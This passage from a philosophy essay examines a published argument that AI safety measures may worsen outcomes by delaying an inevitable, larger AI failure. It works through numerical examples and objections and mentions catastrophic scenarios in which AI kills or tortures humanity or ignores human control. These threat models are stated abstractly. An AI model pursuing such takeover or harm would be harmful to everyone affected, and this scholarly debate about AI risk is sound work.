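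Shapira's opponent in the debate, the engineer John Alioto, objected that Yudkowsky made no exception for countries that never signed the treaty. This is a serious objection to the policy, since such a country would face force under rules it hadn't accepted. But Alioto agreed that it was separate from his other objection, that people like Shapira are far too confident of disaster. When Shapira asked whether he would support the treaty if he came to believe in the danger, Alioto said no, because he was not an expert on politics or military action. He could therefore withhold support from the policy without settling whether AI was dangerous.

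### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, start from the opposite assumption, that AI does threaten humanity. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling in the end, so you would do better to refuse and let her fall while she can only break a few bones. They think AI safety measures may be like the chalk:

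1. A safety failure will occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.
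5. So we shouldn't provide AI safety measures.

The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time. To see how it could work for AI, suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by 20% for every year that the first failure is delayed. The table compares no safety measures with two invented kinds:

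| Safety measures | Yearly chance of a first failure | Chance of ever failing | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fixed quality | 25% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Improving quality | 25%, then half as much each year | 42% | 0.5 |

Halving the yearly risk doubles the average damage if failure is still certain eventually. But if safety keeps improving, AI may never fail, and the average damage falls well below what it would be without safety measures.

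### Three ways to resist, and the replies

Cappelen and his co-authors call the hope in the last row optimism, and they think it is unrealistic. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off switches. Safety also requires increasing precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Even if AI helped us improve safety as fast as the danger grew, risk would still fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

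These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. Still, a small doubt about premise 1 isn't enough to justify safety measures. If the first failure is certain without them, and would be five times as bad if it happened despite them, they reduce the average damage only if they have more than an 80% chance of preventing it altogether.

Cappelen and colleagues also discuss mitigation, or limiting the damage when AI fails. They don't object to ordinary precautions, such as developing antivirals against a virus that AI might spread. But they think mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention and could make the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose damage starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. A failure after five years causes 32 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after three years or seven, the average time is still five years,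 but the average damage is 68 units. They concede that some measures could work like handles fixed to the rock, which both help the climber go higher and soften her fall. In that case, Premise 2 might be false.

People the paper calls holists say that we should consider everything that happens, not only the first failure. They argue that we might learn from a serious failure, or that AI might do enough good before the disaster to outweigh it. The paper responds that its reasoning applies again to every later failure, and that claims about AI's long-term benefits are too speculative to rely on.

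Their own story about a terrorist is a bigger problem for the argument. He plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, his first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. You should obviously save the village, so a worse first disaster doesn't always mean a worse outcome.

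The paper replies that a catastrophe in the village might have led the town to protect itself, and that we can't be sure an AI Armageddon is coming whatever we do, since a powerful AI might ignore us. This reply is consistent with premise 1, because a failure that kills 10,000 people is far short of Armageddon. But the paper accepts that the overall effect of safety measures is then complicated, which makes premise 2 much less secure.

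Premise 2 is also doubtful if damage has an upper limit. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, she is no worse off falling from higher up. Similarly, if AI could already kill everyone, delaying an inevitable failure would give people more years of life. The paper's answer is that AI could do worse than kill us, for instance by torturing people forever.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper raised a different objection, that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky want is a pause or a halt. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but a halt keeps her where she is, so premise 3 doesn't cover it. The paper mentions bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of its argument. The argument counts most strongly against measures that make AI reliable enough for companies to keep building more powerful systems.

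### What each conclusion counts against

People who find the conclusion about safety measures repugnant have to decide which premise to give up. The moral premise, premise 4, is hard to reject here. Some philosophers would reject it for cases such as keeping a promise, but few people think we have a duty to work on AI safety even if we expect it to make things worse.

Most people approve of safety work because they believe it prevents harm. Their approval therefore depends on the facts in premises 1 to 3, so it is no stronger evidence against those premises than the evidence they already have about those facts. But people can judge that it is wrong to attack developers without knowing anything about how AI will behave, so that judgement counts against a moral premise and has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

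It is a mistake to reject the claim that AI is bound to fail because it would imply that safety work is harmful. Anyone defending a particular safety measure should find out whether it can prevent failures or limit their damage, and whether it leads companies to build more powerful systems than they otherwise would.
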